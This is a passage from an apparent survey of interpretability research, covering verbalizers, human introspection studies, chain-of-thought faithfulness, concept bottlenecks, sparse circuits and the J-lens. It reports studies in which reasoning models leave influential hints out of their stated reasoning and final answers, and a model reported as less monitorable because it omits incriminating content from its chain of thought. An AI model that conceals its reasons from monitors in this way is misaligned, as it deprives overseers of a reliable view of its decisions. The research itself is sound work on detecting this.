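A small example shows how a false description can even get the better score. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), and experiments have already established that this state does soften bad news. With invented numbers, a reconstructor might rebuild it from three descriptions as follows:

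| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Active on words like "sorry" | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.04 |
| The same, plus "the model is softening bad news" (true) | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.05 |
| The same, plus "the model is estimating the reader's social class" (false) | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.01 |

If a false description's wording happens to move the rebuilt vector closer to the original than a true description does, training would make the verbalizer more likely to write the false one. Chalnev's verbalizer made this kind of mistake when it described Alice's apples as Sarah's marbles, with little damage to reconstruction. True claims about the input tend to help reconstruction more than false ones, but Šekrst and Geld point out that this evidence doesn't cover claims about what a state does.

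They contrast reconstruction with an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph included a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong about the feature's role, the answer probably wouldn't have changed that way. Similarly, the claim about bad news, unlike the claim about social class, predicts that suppressing the internal state will make the model's replies blunter.

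Interventions aren't perfect either. Šekrst and Geld accept that the Texas feature belongs to the graph's replacement network, although the researchers observed the intervention's effect in Claude itself.

### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists had reached a similar conclusion about people decades earlier. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people who explain why they did something usually judge which causes would be plausible and report those, rather than recalling the process.

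In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Some of the pairs were cues meant to prompt a particular answer later. For instance, the researchers expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave a pair as a reason for an answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

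When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them. These reports had little relation to the real effects. Depending on the answer, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from zero to 2.44 times the estimated number influenced.

In another study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

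Nisbett and Wilson also described the word-pair study to people who hadn't taken part and asked them which cues would affect which answers. These people's guesses correlated with what the students had reported about themselves, and both had a slight negative correlation with the cues' actual effects. So the students' reports showed no sign of privileged access to their own thinking, because someone with only a description of the experiment could have given much the same explanations.

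These results have limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the subjects' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Since the cue doubled the rate of intended answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave one after learning the cue would have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" could be the right explanation. Smith and Miller made the related objection in 1978 that effects measured across groups can't establish what any one person had access to.

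A choice blindness experiment that Johansson and colleagues published in 2005 largely avoids this problem. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, participants looked at two faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, then asked participants for their reasons. Many didn't notice the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers had recorded each person's original choice, so they didn't have to infer the error from a group average. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and explanations of real choices, so a listener could not have relied on the wording to tell them apart.

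A 2021 choice-blindness study using a brain-computer interface found that people's reports drew partly on internal evidence about their decision and partly on the feedback they received. False feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. So people's explanations are not pure invention, even when they are wrong.

Some philosophers think the stocking study doesn't test introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the decision process itself. It holds that a shopper could be right about the thoughts they had while comparing the stockings and still not know that the stockings' position had caused those thoughts. This defence of introspection is less useful to an operator, who often asks what caused a decision.

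### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by introducing a known influence on its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this work to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biases to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought didn't mention it.

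Those were older models not trained specifically to reason. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length and detail did not indicate faithfulness. When reinforcement learning made a model use hints more, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This fits the sceptics' first step well, because the training rewarded the answer and not the account of how the model reached it.

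Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. In one hint, Young told the model that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and in another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option. Models switched 10,276 times, or in about 29% of the runs with a hint, though some of those switches may have been coincidences.

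Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged that its answer depended on the hint. By this measure, the models did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active in a model explained very little of the difference. Young also scored the chains with a second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods often disagreed:

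| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion shows why any single percentage should be interpreted carefully. A chain that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as independently reasoned would pass a keyword search, but it should fail a stricter test of whether it says the answer depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser definition of acknowledgement.

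Operators who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, and the final answer mentioned it about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but an answer might also omit the hint because it is short.

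A model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of its reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that keyword checks can also mislead when a chain mentions a hint that had no influence. For example, a professor's opinion could make a model consider an option it had overlooked. If the model doesn't mention the opinion, its explanation is incomplete, like the shoppers', but the steps it writes could still be the ones that lead to its answer.

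Even an incomplete chain of thought can be useful for detecting misbehaviour. That usefulness is called monitorability, and it may be declining. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

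### Adding by another route

Hint studies concern what a model leaves out, but a model can also describe a method it didn't use. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. Some of its internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

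Other models also add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by rotation, using a method called the Clock algorithm. Suppose the helix makes one full turn every ten numbers, so each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. The last digits of 36 and 59 are 6 and 9, which correspond to 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees. A turn of 180 degrees is five steps, so the last digit of the sum is 5, with no carrying needed to find it.

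Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* also describes circular representations of numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. The model uses the same addition mechanism to work out that six months after August is February.

A model learns to add by getting sums right, but it learns to explain addition from people's explanations, which describe carrying. Ordinary training does little to connect the two skills. Like the students' remarks about Tide, Claude's answer was therefore the most plausible account of how someone might have arrived at the result.

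### How far the argument goes

Fluency is little evidence that an NLA's explanation is true, because the NLA's warm start and KL penalty make both true and false explanations readable. Passing a test can be stronger evidence, depending on how many false explanations also pass. Suppose half of a system's explanations are true, and 90% of the true ones pass a test. If 60% of the false ones also pass, an explanation that passes has a 60% chance of being true, up from 50%. If only 5% of the false ones pass, the chance is about 95%.

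The argument also doesn't show that faithful reports are impossible. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their studies couldn't prove that people are never accurate. Later psychologists separated reports of what someone is thinking during a task from explanations of why they reached a conclusion. Šekrst and Geld cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies which found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, while having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance. An operator might likewise get more accurate reports by asking what a system currently represents than by asking for its reasons. But an NLA isn't directly equivalent to thinking aloud, because its verbalizer interprets a stored activation after the fact, and some verbalizers may do little more than restate the input.

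### Training explanations to be faithful

If the problem is that training doesn't reward true explanations, developers could try rewarding them. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for simple classifications with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an open model based on Llama 2. The models classified the sentiment of tweets, the topic of news headlines, and the logical relationship between two sentences.

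To find a good explanation, Doi and colleagues replaced one word of the input at a time with a blank marker and measured each word's influence:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

Here x is the input, ŷ is the model's original answer, and p is the probability the model gives that answer. In an example with invented probabilities, the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the tweet "I hate waking up early" and 0.40 when "hate" is removed, so the influence of "hate" is 0.55. The word with the greatest influence became the correct explanation for training.

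The models learned to give this explanation by naming the word, rewriting the text with the word blanked out, or replacing the word so that the answer should change ("I love waking up early"). To score an explanation, Doi and colleagues edited the input accordingly and checked whether the model's answer changed. A fluent explanation that named the wrong word would usually fail this test.

Two models, three tasks and three styles make 18 comparisons. Training raised the score in 15 of them. The results for the larger model on tweets were among the better ones:

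| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank out the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

That 59.5% was the highest score. In the other 17 comparisons, fewer than half of the explanations passed even after training. When the task was to name the word, though, the scores on tweets were not far from the best possible. The explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for training, which used the most influential word, passed only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. For most tweets, the model's answer doesn't depend on a single word, so no one-word explanation could have passed.

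There was some evidence that the models had learned something more general than how to name the word. On tweets, training them to name the word also improved their scores in the other two styles, which require rewriting a sentence. Training on the correct classifications, without explanations, didn't produce the same gains. On tasks that a model hadn't trained on, scores improved reliably only for naming the word, and the gains were small. For example, training the larger model on tweets raised its score by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on headlines.

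These results weaken the claim that explanations can't be made to track behaviour, at least for single words in short texts. Doi and colleagues note that training a model to give a faithful chain of thought would be much harder, because every step must influence the later steps as well as the answer. Li and colleagues also took the correct answers from what the model does when they trained explainers to predict the effects of interventions.

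### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

Another reply is to accept that explanations may be false and use them only to decide what to test. If the test is good, it doesn't matter where the hypothesis came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this approach for NLAs, and it worked in the Russian case because they could inspect the training data.

Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best for claims researchers can check by other means, such as those about rhyming or language switching, where operators need it least. In a production model, there is no known truth to compare with an explanation about hidden goals or an unspoken belief that the model is being tested. They propose that NLAs report identifying and characterizing clauses separately, and mark every untested characterization as a hypothesis. They also want developers to publish the error rate for claims that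 readers can check, as a lower bound on the chance of error in the rest.

They also suggest a test that takes relatively little work. Researchers would rewrite a characterizing clause and have the reconstructor convert both versions of the explanation into vectors. If the vectors are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, and the model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

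This makes the objection less damaging, since steering requires a prediction about behaviour, not a record of the model's beliefs. However, steering may not settle which description is right. Suppose an NLA's text says that a model believes it is being tested. A state that merely registers artificial wording in a prompt could respond to the same edits and have the same effects on behaviour. An operator who only needs to predict when the model will behave differently could use either description, as long as both lead to the same predictions. The difference matters if the operator wants to make tests that the model can't recognise, because rewording the prompts would be enough if the state only registers wording, but might fail if the model believes it is being tested.

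## The case for changing the system or teaching its operators

Probes, verbalizers and self-reports all try to describe a finished system in words people already have. Training did not require the system to organise its states around those words, so even the best method may fail. Some researchers conclude that developers should build systems whose states have known meanings from the start. Others would leave the system as it is and teach people its concepts.

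### Doing without the black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should design models that people can follow, rather than explain black boxes afterwards. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that explaining such models afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

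*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) traces the habit of using black boxes to the field's early work on low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing adverts. In a high-stakes decision, even one error may be too many. The paper gives the example of the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. People who used it to decide whether to go outdoors relied on a calculation they couldn't inspect.

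One argument against explaining a black box afterwards is that the explanation will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a short list of rules reproduces a black box's decisions 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, the rules explain a decision the black box didn't make, and the operator can't tell from the rules which cases those are. If the rules are about as accurate as the black box, the operator might as well use them instead.

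This works best when the inputs already mean something, like a patient's age or blood pressure. A rule about the brightness of one pixel wouldn't help anyone, so a network that works from images must be made readable another way.

### Naming the parts of a bird

A concept bottleneck model has to estimate a list of named concepts before it can answer. One network turns the image x into the concepts ĉ, and a second network turns the concepts into the answer ŷ:

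x → ĉ → ŷ

The second network never receives the image, so the answer can depend on the image only through the concepts.

Koh and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In one version, they trained both networks together to reduce

L = L_species + λ · L_concepts

where the first term penalises wrong species, the second penalises wrong attributes, and λ sets how much the attributes count. The models were competitive with ordinary networks at identifying species. They also made fewer errors on the attributes than linear probes on an ordinary network did.

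An operator can correct a concept and see what happens to the answer. Suppose, with invented weights, that the second network tells two seabirds apart like this:

crested auklet = 2 × white eye + 3 × orange-red bill

rhinoceros auklet = 3 × duck-like shape

For one photograph, the first network estimates 0.2 for the white eye, 0.1 for the orange-red bill and 0.6 for the duck-like shape. The crested auklet scores 0.7 and the rhinoceros auklet scores 1.8, so the answer is rhinoceros auklet. The operator can see a white eye and an orange-red bill, and changes both estimates to 1. This raises the crested auklet's score to 5 and changes the answer to crested auklet.

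The bird example and the correction come from *Chat-CBM* (2025), which uses a language model as the second network. This lets the operator add a concept that isn't on the list, such as the feather that curves forward from a crested auklet's forehead. The operator can also tell the model to compare all the concepts instead of relying on one or two.

### What leaks through the concepts

The bottleneck lets through more information than it appears to, because the second network receives 112 numbers between 0 and 1, not 112 yes/no answers. Suppose the first network outputs 0.91 for "white eye" when there is sea behind the bird, and 0.97 when there isn't. An operator would read both as a confident yes, but the second network can get information about the background from the difference.

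Training does little to prevent this. With the usual penalty of −log p for an attribute that is present, the penalty for an estimate of 0.91 is 0.064 higher than for one of 0.97. Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the birds, which reduces the difference to 0.0006, so even a tiny improvement in identifying species would outweigh it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that results depend heavily on λ, since a larger value enforces the concepts more strongly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) criticizes such leakage in its title. Leakage also makes corrections less reliable, because an operator who changes 0.91 to 1 also erases any information the second network was getting from the decimals.

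The bird labels cause a separate problem. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that the original annotators recorded what they could see in each of the 11,788 photographs, and how certain they were. Koh and colleagues replaced these records with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. A bird photographed from behind can therefore have the label "white throat". To predict that label correctly, the network probably has to recognise the species from something else and infer the throat, yet the explanation given to the operator presents the throat as evidence for the species. Before showing such concepts to people, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to remove the photographs in which the relevant part of the bird was hidden.

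Someone also has to choose the concepts and label thousands of examples. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) avoids this by taking the concepts from the model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on an existing vision model, named the features, and used them as the bottleneck. To tell land birds from water birds, they kept only the five most heavily weighted concepts for each class and got 82.8% accuracy. They could then sort the concepts by name into those about birds and those about something else, and delete either group. Although the concepts come from the model, their names can still be wrong.

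### A network with most of its connections missing

A list of named concepts is unlikely to cover everything a language model does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the model's connections instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections to each neuron, a model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

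They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as possible at their average activation and kept the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

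With 12 nodes and 9 connections, the circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and if the average is above a threshold, the model treats the list as nested and closes it with two brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly uses two brackets. But two in forty tokens average 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that ordinary models of similar ability made the same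 mistake. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted an error that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

Interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further than circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

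Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. More complex tasks still involve neurons that serve several functions.

### Training a model to stay readable

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) responds to a weakness in NLAs by proposing a change that requires far fewer resources. Dingeto took a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and altered specific claims in its explanations, one at a time. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of the claims. The test misses some dependence, so the true figure is probably higher. But a linear probe could not read most of the missing details from the activation, so improving the verbalizer alone would probably not have recovered them.

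Dingeto's method, RECAP, therefore changes the target model. During training, it adds small linear classifiers, called heads, that read one layer and must predict content that the developer has designated, such as which words from a list appeared in the recent text. The model and the heads train together to reduce

L = L_LM + w · L_heads

where L_LM is the usual error in predicting text, L_heads is the heads' error, and w sets how much the heads count. This pushes the model to keep the designated content in a form that a linear classifier can read, which Dingeto calls decodability supervision. To rule out a private arrangement between the model and its heads, Dingeto measured the results with fresh probes.

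Dingeto first tried this on small models trained on template stories, where the correct description is always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. For a normally trained model, the NLA's description had her at a market with a mirror, yet its reconstruction score was still 0.94 out of 1. With RECAP, the description included the forest and the compass. RECAP raised the model's text-prediction error, which is measured in nats, by only 0.001.

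Dingeto then used RECAP while giving further training to Pythia-160M, a small language model that had already been trained on ordinary text:

| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fresh probe ranks a text containing a designated word above one without it | 77–80% | 97–99% |
| Share of the words stated by the verbalizer that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Chance that a probe ranks one of the verbalizer's true claims above a false one | 82% | 96% |

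Even with RECAP, more than half of the words the verbalizer stated were false, so the main benefit is that an operator can check the verbalizer's claims against a probe. The advantage disappeared for words that Dingeto had not designated, so RECAP, like an ordinary probe, helps only with content that someone has thought of in advance.

For 64 designated words, prediction error rose by 0.010 nats, an increase not clearly different from zero, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%. For 512 words, error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by about 13–18%. The heads also need to stay in use during further training to preserve the benefit. When Dingeto trained the model further without them, most of the benefit was gone within 250 steps, but using them on every tenth step preserved much of it.

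RECAP also doesn't make the model use the designated content. Replacing the activations that held it barely changed the model's behaviour, so on the strictest view the content may hardly count as a representation.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The alternative to redesigning the system is to teach its operators, and the best test of this comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues found that probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players didn't have.

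They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector v, with few nonzero entries, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

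at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activation in the preferred line and z⁻ is its activation in an inferior one. Such a vector stands for something that the preferred line has more of. They reversed the inequality to find things that the preferred line avoids.

Many of these vectors could be familiar ideas, or quirks of one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for a concept and trained it on positions illustrating that concept. They then tested it on new positions and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
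- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The novelty filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, not that no human player has ever thought of it.

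Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

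| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the position around Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards. With another concept, which involved valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying its lines but failed to find its move in a puzzle afterwards.

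All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, and one of them solved only one more. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The second set of puzzles might also have been easier. The study included networks that studied random positions but no grandmasters who did, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. But the scores may understate what they learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

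A study this small can show that such teaching is feasible with some of the best players in the world, but not how large the effect is or whether ordinary operators could learn the same way. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is worded a little more cautiously than the preprint, saying that the results "suggest" an improvement rather than "show" one.

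The grandmasters also learned the concepts without being given definitions. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Their closest description of one concept is, roughly, dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board. A player who has learned it may predict AlphaZero's moves better but be unable to explain why to anyone else.

### Inventing a word and asking what it means

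People who need to discuss a new idea often invent a word for it. John Hewitt thinks they will have to do this to understand language models. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, he argues that existing human languages are inadequate for describing concepts that models derive from trillions of tokens.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. A language model stores a vector for every word in its vocabulary. For each new word, the researchers added a vector and kept the rest of the model fixed. They put the word into requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~concept answer" and paired each request with an answer that had the property they wanted, such as being one sentence long. Training adjusted the new vector to make those answers more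 likely and, in the final version, to make the model's usual kind of answer less likely. Each word had 2,100 training examples.

Although the training examples contained no definitions, Gemma could often describe the new word. After training on incorrect answers, it defined the word as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers, "like a digital shrug". Other definitions seemed wrong. For a word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym.

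Hewitt and colleagues tested such definitions by substituting them for the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. They scored definitions on a scale where 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples. Since those examples averaged 1.2 sentences, "lack" would score (42.9 − 15.8)/(42.9 − 1.2), or 65%. The word also shortened the answers of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

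For longer definitions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini condense the replies into one instruction. The results for seven behaviours were:

| Behaviour in the examples | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
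| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A high score shows that a definition produces the right behaviour, but the definition can still be inaccurate. The definition for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. It scored 127% because it made the answers more wrong than the examples that had given the word its meaning. Gemini may also have relied on how Gemma was writing, such as an unusual number of "likes", rather than on what Gemma reported.

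The synonyms also probably reflect the word that training started from more than anything the model learned from the examples. Training has to start from the vector of an existing word. For the word trained on short answers, that was "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word trained on frequent use of "like", it was "single", and the synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

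All seven behaviours the researchers chose already had names, so the experiment tests the method more than it reveals anything unfamiliar. A harder case was a new word for answers that a Gemini model would give a higher probability, a property with no everyday name. Gemma gave such an answer 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. That shows control over the concept, but Hewitt and colleagues tested definitions only for the seven simpler behaviours. Hewitt accepts that nobody yet knows when models can define what they have learned.

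### Systems that already exist

The obvious objection to redesign is that developers have already built their frontier systems another way and won't accept much worse performance to make them readable. This objection is strong against weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues respond with "bridges", which translate activations between an existing model and a sparse one trained to imitate it. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change back into the existing model, which became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect, and both tests used models with only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse copies for narrow but important behaviours such as deception, which would take less compute than copying a whole frontier model.

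The objection is weaker against RECAP, because Dingeto added the heads to Pythia-160M after its main training. A developer could do the same to a larger model during later training, though Dingeto has not tested this at frontier scale. The method doesn't help an operator who can't retrain the model.

Rudin's argument is about whether high-stakes decisions require black boxes, more than about frontier systems. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* doubts that they ever do, so the existence of powerful black boxes is no reason to use them. That is persuasive for a hospital that wants to predict a risk from a dozen measurements. It is less useful to the operator of a coding assistant, because nobody has an interpretable model that can do the same work.

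Teaching people avoids the objection because it leaves the system unchanged. But Schut's method used AlphaZero's search to compare good and bad lines of play, and its chosen moves to grade the answers. A language model giving advice usually has neither. Neologism learning needs no search, but it needs examples, so someone must first notice a behaviour worth naming. One possible source of examples is text that looks meaningless to people but can pass a concept from one model to another of the same family. Hewitt and colleagues suggest training new words on such text, so that researchers could ask a model what it had learned from it.

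## How much of a system's internal state can be put into words

Hewitt expects people to need new words for what language models learn. Anyone who relies on a verbalizer or a self-report assumes that existing words cover most of what matters. Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure how much of an activation a text can reproduce, or how much of the system's behaviour depends on the part that words can express. The two measures can give very different results, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal states that a model could report if asked, whether or not it ever does.

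### From an activation to a list of words

Their instrument, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would alter what the model writes from then on. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of an output vector for a small change in one number of an input vector. The input here is h_ℓ,t, the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. The output is h_final,t′, the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables:

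J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

E means the average over pairs of tokens with t′ ≥ t, and over 1,000 texts similar to the model's original training data. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The product J_ℓ h is the activation's average effect on the last layer, and norm rescales it. W_U is the model's own matrix for converting a last-layer vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The researcher then sorts the tokens by these numbers and reads the highest-ranked ones.

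Averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from the effect an activation happens to have in one context. Suppose that a small push along one direction raises the scores of three words by these invented amounts:

| Context | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the animal's legs | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Question about what the animal builds | 0.9 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Request to name the animal | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
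| Text on another subject | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The push makes "spider" more likely in every context, so "spider" has the highest average. The first question alone would suggest that the direction means "eight", because the model uses the concept to answer "eight" when someone asks about legs.

The older logit lens uses the same formula without J_ℓ. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens also gives readable words in earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't.

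In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but as it did, the list showed "arithmetic" at early layers, "nine" at later ones and "seven" later still. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 rose to the top of the lists first, then 42, then 49. In the last few layers, the list mostly predicts the next word of the output, so researchers have to look for unspoken content in the middle of the network.

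### Less than a tenth of the activation

The J-lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so with enough of these directions one could build almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of them can build:

h_J = Σ aᵢvᵢ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0 and at most k terms

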